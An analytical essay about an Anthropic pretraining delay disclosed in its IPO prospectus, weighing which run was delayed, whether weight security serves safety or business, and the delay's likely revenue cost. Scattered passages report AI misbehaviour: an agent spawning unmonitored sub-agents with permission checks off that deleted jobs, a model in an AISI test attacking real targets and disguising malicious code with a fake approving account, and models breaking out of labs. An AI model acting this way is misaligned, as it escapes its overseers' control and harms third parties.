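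The last question is whether anything, such as a law, a contract or its own published policy, would make Anthropic delay training again. If nothing would, even someone who fully accepts the first reading is relying on the judgement of a few managers, who will have to consider the share price the next time they make the decision.

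## Which model was delayed, and when

Anthropic did not name the model or give dates for the delay in its prospectus, so identifying the model means comparing the passage with what the company did during the rest of 2026. A matching event must concern pretraining, last more than a month, and have theft of the weights as its main reason. Anthropic must also have decided on it by 26 October, when it filed.

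The two events that best match the delay disclosed in the filing are a company-wide security effort in spring 2026 and the November postponement. Anthropic could also have held back another model between the two.

### The February rollback and the April freeze

In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. Anthropic traced the notes to training environments whose instructions mentioned a reviewer. Because the company undid part of a run, "halt" would describe this rollback better than it describes the delay. But the rollback affected only three days of reinforcement learning and was unrelated to theft.

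The April freeze is easier to mistake for the delay because it lasted roughly a month. Anthropic had more new RL environments than it could vet, and it had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because a model that is rewarded or penalised for its written reasoning may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic attributed the accidental training to several misconfigurations, and while looking for them it found other problems in code that had built up over time.

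Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments and rebuilt the system underneath them. The teams that owned the environments spent the month testing and repairing them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before another training run could use it. Freezing the environments did not necessarily stop model training, and Anthropic doesn't say how much RL continued during the freeze. The freeze had no stated connection to pretraining or theft.

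### The security effort of spring 2026

In early April, the month of the freeze, Anthropic's security team began leading a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences, which took priority over other projects, including research, when necessary. Anthropic says it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown its older methods of controlling access, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

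Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or RL to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

This matches the prospectus well. The effort was partly meant to prevent theft of the model weights, and it was largely finished by October. Moving researchers off pretraining would tend to slow the next run even if nobody had formally postponed it. A security team whose work took priority over research might also have been able to hold up a run until the computing cluster was secure.

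The length of the delay fits less well. Early April to early summer is two to three months, and "more than a month" would be an odd way to describe a delay that lasted the whole time. But a new run wouldn't have had to wait for every team. Pretraining could have started once the cluster and the storage for the weights were ready, while other engineers were still finishing the work elsewhere in the company.

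However, Anthropic's 31 August post, the main account of the effort, doesn't mention a delay to pretraining. Anthropic introduces the post as a description of pacing within one company, and defines pacing as decisions that put safety before speed when the two conflict. Holding back a frontier run for a month would have been the best example in the post. If that had happened, Anthropic left it out while including a three-day rollback.

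The omission also fits badly with Amodei's account of how Anthropic is supposed to influence its rivals, because they can't copy a delay they haven't heard about. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic.

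One possible explanation is that Anthropic wanted to keep its schedule secret. By August it had already announced the model involved in the rollback, but the delayed model may still have been secret. However, Amodei later published the planned and revised months for the next run, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Even if the delay happened in spring, the model is hard to identify. Anthropic had finished training Mythos by late March, before the effort began. Claude Mythos 5 is also unlikely, because the UK AI Security Institute had tested it by 4 August. If Anthropic had held back its pretraining from early April to mid-May, the company would have had less than 12 weeks for pretraining, RL and testing. A later model is more likely, perhaps one that began pretraining around the start of summer.

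### The postponement from November to January

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. His first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had called in September for AI companies to slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, having democratic governments and industry manage the pace together, and seeking coordination with China.

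In the second essay, Amodei proposes laws covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and the pacing of frontier development. He presents the postponement as one of several first steps by Anthropic towards following such laws voluntarily.

Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the passage of the filing quoted by StanislavKrym. The company had "recently decided" that its alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and security were not yet good enough for training the next generation of models. Amodei's main reasons for the delay were to improve the model's alignment and the security guarding its weights.

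Amodei says Anthropic delayed the training "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", a phrase the Associated Press also quotes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He says that neither a safety or security incident nor a "credible concern that such an incident had occurred" prompted the decision.

January is a target and could slip. Amodei wrote that Anthropic might wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

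Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users) to alignment and other safety projects. Rojas describes their old teams as the ones dedicated to pushing the frontier. The postponement therefore involved more than a schedule change, since these employees would otherwise have been making the next model more capable.

Gangwar (2026) reported a third measure in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model to improve future ones. It corresponds to the part of Amodei's proposed legislation meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The wait would presumably give staff time to test a model before it helps train another. Gangwar describes it as a rule that Anthropic is introducing, while Johnson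 calls it an experiment. It begins when a new model is ready for use, so it is separate from the six-week delay.

Much of the company's work continued. The postponement applies to one model's pretraining rather than to all research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Rojas notes that it doesn't affect the models already on sale. Anthropic could also keep training its existing base models with reinforcement learning, though with fewer people. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

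The same essay describes two delays at other stages. Anthropic had recently held back the general release of some new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Johnson confuses the postponement of training with restrictions on release and internal use, which applied to models that Anthropic had already trained. He reports that Amodei had decided to delay the new model's public release and limit its use by employees, and that this gave researchers six more weeks. That can't be right for a model whose pretraining hasn't begun, because employees would have nothing to use yet.

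### Could the prospectus describe the November postponement?

On most points, the two accounts could describe the same delay. Both concern pretraining a new frontier model and protecting its weights, and six weeks is more than a month. The obvious objection is that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before the run was due to start, yet Radar Digital and EconoTimes both report in the past tense that the company "delayed" it.

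The delay may not have been over when the prospectus was filed, even though the prospectus uses the past tense. An airline can announce on Monday that it has delayed Friday's flight. Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Even if Anthropic had originally planned to start on 1 November, only 29 days of that delay had passed. He was describing a decision, and the lawyers who wrote the prospectus may have been doing the same.

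For that to be true, Anthropic must have decided before 26 October, at least five weeks before Amodei said it had "recently decided". This is plausible because a company would normally know in October whether a huge training run planned for November was going ahead, and "recently" can easily cover five or six weeks.

The share sale is another reason to think that the passage on the delay refers to the postponed November run. That run had to be postponed by the end of November at the latest, and the decision probably came before the prospectus took effect on 18 November. Anthropic's lawyers would then have had good reason to tell investors that the next frontier model would be late. If the passage refers to this postponement, they did so without giving the model's name or the dates. If it refers to an earlier model, the company may have sold its shares without specifically mentioning the delay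 then affecting its next one. This argument is only suggestive, because the lawyers could have thought that six weeks was too little to matter to investors, or that the general warnings about safety slowing the company covered the delay.

Several details suggest that the filing and Amodei may be describing different delays. Amodei gives improving alignment as one of the two main reasons for the postponement, while Radar Digital and EconoTimes report only protection against theft. Lawyers might have left out alignment because the passage in the filing was about theft, but they would have been omitting a reason that Amodei treats as a main one.

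Another obstacle is that Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. He would have been less likely to write that if the company had plainly told investors it was holding back its next model. But he could have missed a vague sentence among so many pages of risk factors, or read it as being about ordinary security.

The press treated Amodei's announcement as new. Axios ran the headline *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This is weak evidence about whether the delay was the one in the prospectus, because Axios had left that one out of its main article on the filing's risks. Coverage by an EconoTimes reporter is slightly better evidence. The reporter wrote about the delay in the prospectus on 19 November, then eleven days later began an article on Amodei's essay by saying that Anthropic "will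 defer" pretraining, as though the decision were news.

Amodei does not mention the prospectus in the passage announcing the postponement, and neither does Johnson. The case that the two accounts describe the same delay therefore depends on their similarities, but a company worried about theft might delay more than one model for that reason.

There is also some doubt about whether the November date was real. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend time and computing power on the later stages, as part of a natural cycle. Another reader replied that someone at the company would probably blow the whistle if it used the announcement as cover. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because the source for the original date is Amodei's essay.

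### A model between the two

If Archimedes's guess is right, there was at least one more new base model in 2026, which began pretraining after Mythos and finished before November. Amodei's remarks about other delays fit this, since Anthropic had new frontier models awaiting release in the autumn, but they don't prove it, because those models could have come from further training of an older base model.

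A delay to such a run in late summer or early autumn would explain why Anthropic didn't mention it in the post of 31 August, if it hadn't started by then. It could also have been over or nearly over by the time the company filed. To have lasted more than a month by 26 October, the delay would have had to begin by about 25 September.

Anthropic wrote in the August post that the July incidents had made better cybersecurity even more urgent than it had believed, and that it was redoubling its efforts. This could have led the company to apply a stricter standard to the next run it had planned.

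Alternatively, Anthropic may have postponed the same model twice, first from early autumn to November and then to January, with the prospectus describing the first postponement. Amodei gives November as the starting point and does not say that it was a revised date. Nothing rules this out, but there is no separate evidence of the first postponement.

Anthropic described a large security effort in spring and a postponed run in November. For the months between them, it has described more security work but no run that it held back, which weakens every version of the idea that the delay happened in summer. A summer delay is possible mainly because Anthropic has disclosed so little about its training schedule.

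### The likeliest answer

| | Spring 2026 | Summer or early autumn 2026 | The November postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of a late pretraining run** | Researchers moved out of pretraining, but no late run reported | None beyond the prospectus | Amodei announced it |
| **Reason** | Defences falling behind, with Mythos a target for attackers | Unknown, though security work increased after July | Security of the weights, and alignment |
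| **Length** | Two to three months for the whole effort | Unknown | At least six weeks |
| **Position on 26 October** | Finished | Finished or under way | Still ahead, though perhaps already decided |

Spring is the best guess for when the delay happened, by a small margin. It is the only period before the filing in which Anthropic is known to have put security ahead of research, and the two outlets' reports read most naturally as describing a delay that was over by October. The guess remains uncertain because the August post does not mention a delay.

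The November postponement is the second most likely candidate. It would clearly be the most likely if Anthropic had filed in December, and Amodei's own use of "delayed" removes much of the objection about dates. But the company would still have had to make the decision by late October, and neither outlet mentions alignment. Reasonable odds might be one in two for spring, one in three for the November postponement and one in six for a model in between. These are rough judgements that a brief clarification from Anthropic could overturn.

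Whether Anthropic delayed frontier pretraining once or twice in 2026 depends on which delay the prospectus describes. If it describes one in spring or summer, the company held back two runs, or the same run twice. If it describes the November postponement, there was one delay, and investors learned of it five weeks before the public learned which model it affected.

### What would settle it

The S-1 is public, and the exact wording of the passage is the first thing to check. The past tense alone wouldn't settle which delay it describes, for the reason Amodei's essay shows. A phrase like "earlier this year" would nearly rule out the November postponement, and a reference to "our next model" would make that postponement the most likely candidate.

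Earlier drafts of the filing would be better evidence of when the delay happened. Anthropic submitted the first draft confidentially on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). Under SEC policy, a company that uses confidential review must make its drafts public at least 15 days before its roadshow, so this one should be available. If it already contains the passage about the delay, the delay dates from the spring or earlier and cannot be the November postponement.

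Finding no passage about the delay in the June draft would prove less than finding one, because lawyers add risk factors as they revise. If the passage appeared in the draft that leaked in September but not in the June draft, that would suggest a summer delay, or a spring delay that the lawyers were slow to include. If it first appeared in late October, the delay would be much more likely to be the November postponement.

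Later amendments to the filing could also help date the delay. Radar Digital reported a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, and EconoTimes gave the same length on 19 November. If the run had still been waiting, with no date set, the delay would have grown by 24 days between the two reports, and the lawyers might have updated the figure. The unchanged figure suggests that the delay had ended or that Anthropic had fixed its length in advance. That makes an open-ended delay in September or October less likely, but it doesn't show whether the delay was in spring or November.

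Anthropic could identify the delayed run in the model's system card, the document a developer releases with a model to describe its training and testing. A statement that pretraining started late for security reasons would be enough. Anthropic's next Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, may also have relevant details, because the company promised in August to say more there about its security work.

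Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic will also have to file annual reports, which normally include updated risk factors. By the time it writes the first one, the January start will have happened or slipped again. Anthropic may have to disclose both the November postponement and the delay from the prospectus in that report, and readers could then see whether it describes them as one event or two.

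## Whether protecting model weights is a safety measure or a business one

Anthropic gave protection against theft as its reason for delaying the training run, whichever run it was, and that reason fits either a safety motive or a commercial one. How theft works and what Anthropic did to prevent it offer some evidence about which motive it had.

### Why secure the cluster before the run starts

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The incident appears in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's walkthrough of the 186 pages on risk that Anthropic published on 14 August. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of finding out about it.

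Anthropic could do that because the model had never left its control. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic would have had no key to revoke. They could have run the model for as long as they liked, without Anthropic's classifiers screening their requests, and trained it further to remove any remaining tendency to refuse. A copy taken during pretraining would be cruder, but a thief with enough chips could finish the training, and there would be even less of that tendency to remove because a base model has not yet been trained to refuse anything.

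A long run produces many checkpoints, and each one is another file to guard. Changing the defences during the run is also awkward. If staff block outbound traffic from the cluster three weeks into training, they may cut off a program the run depends on and crash it. An intruder who got in before the change may also still be there afterwards.

Many people and programs, now including AI agents, can reach a training cluster. The same blog post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks switched off and no monitoring. Anthropic discovered them when one deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. An agent quietly copying files might have gone unnoticed, although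 other controls could have stopped the files from leaving. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass.

### Three threats and the defences against them

Anthropic's 31 August post names three threats to its systems: outsiders may steal its weights or intellectual property, its own models may hack their way out, and attackers may use AI models, Anthropic's or anyone else's, to break in. It says all three have grown more acute with Mythos-class models. Only theft appears in the reported reason for the delay, though a thief could use a hijacked model to carry it out.

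Anthropic cut the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Standing access stays in force even when unused, so every such account is worth stealing. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, so programs can send data only to approved destinations. Internal services must now verify each other's identity, so an intruder who controls one machine can't simply pose as another. The company retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments in which its programs run, and extended its monitoring of individual machines.

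The August Risk Report lists ten controls on the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. They include approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, hardware security keys, and limits on how fast data can leave. A two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes to copy over a connection carrying one gigabyte a second. At one megabyte a second it would take 23 days. A thief could shrink the model to a quarter of its size by storing each number less precisely, but that would still leave almost six days in which somebody might notice. (The speeds are only illustrations, since Anthropic doesn't publish its limits.)

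Some defences are meant to catch an intruder who has already got in. Anthropic's policy page still includes an October 2024 plan to install decoys, including fake model weights (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody has a legitimate reason to open those files, so anyone who does reveals themselves as an intruder.

Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become more tempting as it closes the easier ways of copying its models. One of these is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on thousands of another model's answers. To make this harder, Anthropic has started rewriting some of the text its models produce between steps of a task, so that it is less useful for training a copy, and is checking customers more strictly. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, made much the same argument about weight theft by Chinese companies.

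### The standard Anthropic set itself

Anthropic's standard for its most capable models in 2026 was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. ASL-3 is part of the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers the safeguards Anthropic applies as its models become more capable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company first used ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4.

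The ASL-3 security standard covers attacks by criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or by states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic admits in the August Risk Report that it does not meet a higher standard that would include them, and says no other frontier developer does either.

Anthropic had narrowed the standard in May 2025, the month it first applied it. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded sophisticated insiders generally, whom it defined by their access to systems that process model weights. Whether this definition covers employees of the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models is debatable, since they may be able to reach the machines without having permission to access the weights.

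The level of protection depends on what a model could help people do. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, ASL-3 protection is the minimum for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. If a model could help expert teams make something far worse than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. It recommends much stronger protection for the industry as a whole, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, but does not commit to reaching that level alone.

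In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Level 4 would protect weights from state-level adversaries. Anthropic moved Level 4 from its commitments to its recommendations, which they regard as a weakening, though they note that the company kept all its existing protections.

The policy's four categories of catastrophic risk don't include hacking, the ability Mythos became known for. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without the policy requiring stronger protection for its weights.

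Anthropic believes it meets ASL-3. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Williams and Freund also describe the ASL-3 security protections as already in place.

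Outsiders can't confirm this. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public Risk Report without saying which six. The protections against misuse also had a serious gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were off for all the outside workers who give feedback on the models, which covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting disabled the logs that would have shown what the classifiers missed. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. But it overlooked this gap in ASL-3's misuse protections for eleven months, so its assurance about ASL-3's weight security deserves some caution.

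If Anthropic did meet ASL-3, its policy did not require the delay, and the company was holding its next model to a higher standard, though how much higher is unclear. One goal in the Roadmap is to broadly harden its systems, by 1 July 2027, against attempts to compromise its weights and training. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and in October it added the physical security of its data centres. The run it postponed from November is due to start in January, almost six months before the target, so Anthropic evidently doesn't think it has to finish the hardening before it trains a more capable model.

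### The case for safety

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show what a thief might do with a stolen model. Over four days in July, the institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models with internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten runs a model attacked real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. In the worst case, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the agent tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to make it look as though somebody had approved the change.

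The institute had not approved any of this. A thief could request it on as many copies of the model as their chips could run, and no one at Anthropic could stop them.

The most dangerous thief of model weights might be a government. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. *The Checklist*, a LessWrong essay on what AI safety will require, predicts that the weights of sufficiently powerful models will be among the most sought-after resources in geopolitics. Theft could also make it harder to slow AI development. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and a successful theft could erase that lead in days.

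Anthropic also treated weight theft as a public danger well before it sold shares. In May 2025 it adopted ASL-3 in anticipation of more dangerous models, although its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hadn't required it. Its June 2026 proposals for AI legislation included the unauthorised copying of weights in the definition of a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would have had little reason to propose that if it saw theft only as a loss of property.

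### The case for business

Anthropic has a large financial stake in protecting its weights. EconoTimes reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in nine months and has committed to spending $900.9 billion on infrastructure. It can afford that spending only if customers keep paying for its models rather than for stolen copies.

Theft of the weights might still do less commercial damage than it seems. A bank or a hospital is unlikely to buy a stolen copy of Claude from criminals, and a foreign intelligence service may have no interest in selling one. Anthropic might lose more if a competitor learned its training methods, because it could use them in its own models and sell those openly.

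Radar Digital reports that the filing mentions intellectual property, which is the best evidence for a business motive because a competitor would most want Anthropic's methods, while a terrorist could use the weights right away. The distinction isn't clean, though, since a hostile government with those methods and enough chips could train its own dangerous model.

Many of the defences serve both safety and business purposes. For example, when Anthropic reduces the number of accounts with standing access, it protects both the weights and its customers' data.

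### Would a purely commercial company have waited?

A company interested only in money would compare the cost of waiting with the loss it expected to avoid. If a theft would cost it $50 billion and a month of security work lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points, a month's delay is worth $1 billion to the company. If it also counts $200 billion of harm to other people, the delay is worth $5 billion.

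With these invented figures, a delay costing $500 million makes sense whether or not the company counts harm to other people, so it wouldn't reveal its motive. Only a delay costing between $1 billion and $5 billion would show that the company cared about other people. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real figures, and the company may have only rough guesses about the chance of theft.

Anthropic's choice to secure the cluster before the run, rather than during it, is also consistent with either motive. Early checkpoints are almost worthless to both a competitor and a terrorist, so Anthropic could in principle have started on time and finished the security work in the first few weeks. But the training code and the data recipe are on the cluster from the first day, which would suggest that Anthropic waited to protect trade secrets. Waiting makes sense for safety too, though, if the work would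 have interrupted the run or if Anthropic couldn't be sure of finishing it before the weights became dangerous.

The length of the delay suggests that Anthropic was fixing weaknesses it knew how to fix, rather than waiting until it could keep out the best-resourced governments, which would take far longer than a month or two. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety targets, records that by May the company doubted it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. It shifted resources from that research to the general hardening, which it expected to improve safety more and sooner.

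A critic could say that a company truly afraid of states stealing its models would not train the next one until it could prevent the theft. Anthropic answers in its RSP that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but it also lets the company keep building its product.

Anthropic's rivals face many of the same thieves and also have valuable models to protect. If commercial interest alone were enough to justify a delay like this, one might expect some of them to have made one, but the known cases had causes other than the risk of weight theft. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a break-in by its own models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed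 the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities.

This counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. It would count for more if companies normally announced such delays, but Anthropic disclosed its own in a prospectus, and a rival that had not filed one could have delayed training without anyone outside knowing. A rival may also have had no reason to delay because its defences were ready on time.

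Commercial interest was probably enough to justify a delay of about a month, if it cost Anthropic little. The company's earlier policies make it likely that safety mattered too. Models that Anthropic doesn't plan to sell, such as the "Model 2" in Axios' headline, do little to separate the two motives. Employees use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so it is commercially valuable even without customers.

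### Security and the model's own behaviour

Protecting the weights doesn't change what a model has learned to do. In his November essay, as quoted by Johnson, Amodei wrote that whether a company loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A company could have perfect defences against theft and still fail at all of these.

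Protecting model weights partly serves both purposes, because a model trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's computers would face the same blocked traffic and limits on transfer speed as a human thief. Anthropic's April risk report on Mythos Preview groups weight security with sandboxes as "blocking interventions". These measures can contain a badly behaved model while it is inside the company, but they don't help once a customer or tester is using it elsewhere.

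In the British test, for example, the institute had Anthropic's permission to use Mythos 5 when the model attacked real targets, so stronger protection against theft of the weights would not have prevented the attacks.

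## What the delay may have cost

Nobody has published a figure for what the delay cost Anthropic or reported that it made a product late. According to Radar Digital, the filing doesn't say whether the launch schedule changed. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but the essay gives no amounts and doesn't mention the delay.

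Anthropic's accounts do at least show how much a month could be worth to the company.

### What a month of growth is worth

In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) goes through the amended S-1 of 2 November and reports that Anthropic took in $11,555 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $16,956 million in the third. The third-quarter figure replaces a preliminary $16.8 billion that Anthropic had shown investors.

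Revenue therefore grew by 46.7% in three months, or about 13.6% a month with compounding. If the delay had moved the whole growth curve back by one month, Anthropic would have earned each month what it otherwise earned the month before, which is 12% less (1 ÷ 1.136 ≈ 0.88). Third-quarter revenue averaged $5.65 billion a month, so Anthropic would have lost about $0.68 billion for each month the lag lasted, or $2.0 billion over a full quarter. The preliminary revenue figure gives a similar loss of $0.66 billion a month.

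The loss in any month is the dollar amount by which revenue would have grown that month, so a bigger company doesn't necessarily lose more. If Anthropic's revenue were $10 billion a month and growing 5% a month, the same lag would lose it only $0.48 billion.

| Assumption | Revenue lost for each month of lag |
|---|---|
| The model comes out on time | Nothing |
| Half of the growth arrives a month late | About $0.34 billion |
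| All of the growth arrives a month late | About $0.68 billion |
| All of the growth arrives a month and a half late | About $1.0 billion |
| All of the growth arrives a month late, at the second quarter's revenue and growth rate | About $1.0 billion |

These are large sums, but Anthropic could afford them. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the filing that price cuts accompanying new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. One month of the lag in the main example would have cost slightly more than that. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

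The example uses third-quarter revenue only to give a sense of scale. A late start to pretraining does not reduce sales until the date the model would otherwise have gone on sale, months later. If release comes six months after pretraining starts, a delay in April would first reduce revenue in October, and the November postponement would first reduce it around May 2027. Neither loss would appear in the nine months of accounts that investors saw before the IPO.

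The delay alone doesn't explain why growth slowed from about 144% to 47% in the third quarter. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it would have reached about $28 billion. A one-month delay to that growth would have reduced it to about $21 billion, still $4 billion more than Anthropic's actual revenue. Mowshowitz suggests more ordinary explanations: users disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and Fable had problems over data retention. Some people also claim that customers use AI less in the summer.

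### Why the true figure could be near zero, or higher

Anthropic may have made up the lost month and released the model on time, in which case the delay would have cost only what the company spent on catching up. Even if the model came out late, the lag would end once a later model was released on its original date.

Customers may also have spent more on the models already available. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, so customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they had then. Some of that growth surely came from better models, but a company still moving its programmers onto Claude will probably keep doing so during a month without a new version. Anthropic has cut prices when it released new versions, so a late release could also keep prices up a little longer.

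Anthropic's customers can leave quickly. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A software company that pays by the token can send its requests to OpenAI next week if OpenAI's model is better. It may not come back when Claude catches up, and then Anthropic loses the future growth in that customer's spending as well as a month of revenue.

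Departures alone would have cost $0.68 billion a month only if Anthropic had lost customers who provided 12% of its revenue. That seems a large loss for one late model to cause. It is more plausible if the rival's new model is much better and the delay follows several disappointing releases, which was roughly Anthropic's position in the third quarter.

Fortune reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and that Anthropic paused its own RL training. Anthropic would have lost less ground to OpenAI if the delay fell at about the same time as OpenAI's pause, which would have made little difference to a delay in April.

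The security work also took people away from other jobs. If the delay was part of the spring effort, it accounts for some of the cost of reassigning about 150 product engineers. At an illustrative $1 million a year per engineer, two to three months of their time comes to between $25 million and $38 million, which is small beside the revenue estimates. Axios also reported that product teams paused development of new features, and those features could easily have been worth more than the engineers' time. But Anthropic might have moved the engineers without delaying any training run, so only part of this cost is due to the delay.

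IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026), which covers the November announcement, is the only report of delayed launches. According to it, Anthropic postponed some product launches as well as the training of its next model. Those products are very unlikely to have depended on a model whose pretraining hadn't begun. They were more likely the finished models that Anthropic was holding back while it improved its misuse classifiers, so their lost sales shouldn't be added to the cost of starting pretraining late.

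The lost profit is also smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic needs less computing power when customers send fewer requests. How much this saves depends on whether Anthropic can use the spare chips for something else or cancel its commitments for them, and it mostly can't cancel.

### What happens to the reserved chips

Anthropic rents most of its computing power under long contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a September draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion in commitments over the next decade, most of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The total had reached about $895.4 billion by the November amendment. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027, an average of almost $6 billion a month.

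So starting a run late saves almost no rent. The cost depends on what the chips do in the meantime.

In the worst case, the chips sit idle. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the filing, Parekh (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. That is about $5.5 billion, or $1.85 billion a month, which covers everything from answering customers to training and small experiments. If the cluster for one pretraining run accounted for a fifth of that spending (an invented share), an idle month would waste about $370 million. This would add to any lost revenue, because the run would still need its full time on the chips afterwards.

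Anthropic had good reason to avoid that. In the third quarter it was so short of computing power that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity, which, in the filing's words, "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Nolan reports that this spending was a large part of why the adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic could have used a cluster that was between training runs for other work, and so rented less short-term capacity. If the delay fell in the summer, it might have reduced the computing bill for a few weeks.

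But the chips may have been unavailable for other work if engineers were rebuilding the cluster's network or changing who could log in to it. Anthropic would also have had to pay for short-term capacity it had already ordered. Even if other work could use the chips, the saving is partly temporary. Once the run starts, it occupies the cluster for as long as it would have before, so whatever Anthropic had planned for those weeks has to wait or move to rented chips.

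The balance should improve as Anthropic opens its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to use in place of short-term capacity. But with more chips of its own and fewer expensive rentals to replace, Anthropic would gain less from lending out a cluster during a training delay, so the next delay could cost more in idle machines than this one did.

### What investors were told, and how they reacted

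Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow it down, and that its growth would slow anyway. It said the slowdown could be significant, according to Parekh, and attributed it to its business getting larger and its market maturing. MarketWatch quotes the prospectus as adding that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Investors could not tell from these warnings how much growth Anthropic expected to lose to safety measures, let alone to this delay.

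The analysts whom MarketWatch quoted after the amended filing commented on computing costs rather than the delay. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research thought that Anthropic had used its capital efficiently but that its move towards direct control of its computing resources would test this. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook estimated that the company's value could fall from $1.42 trillion to $1.27 trillion if it spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue didn't keep up. That $150 billion fall is about 75 times the $2.0 billion that Anthropic would lose from a quarter of the lag in the main example, so the analysts' priorities make sense.

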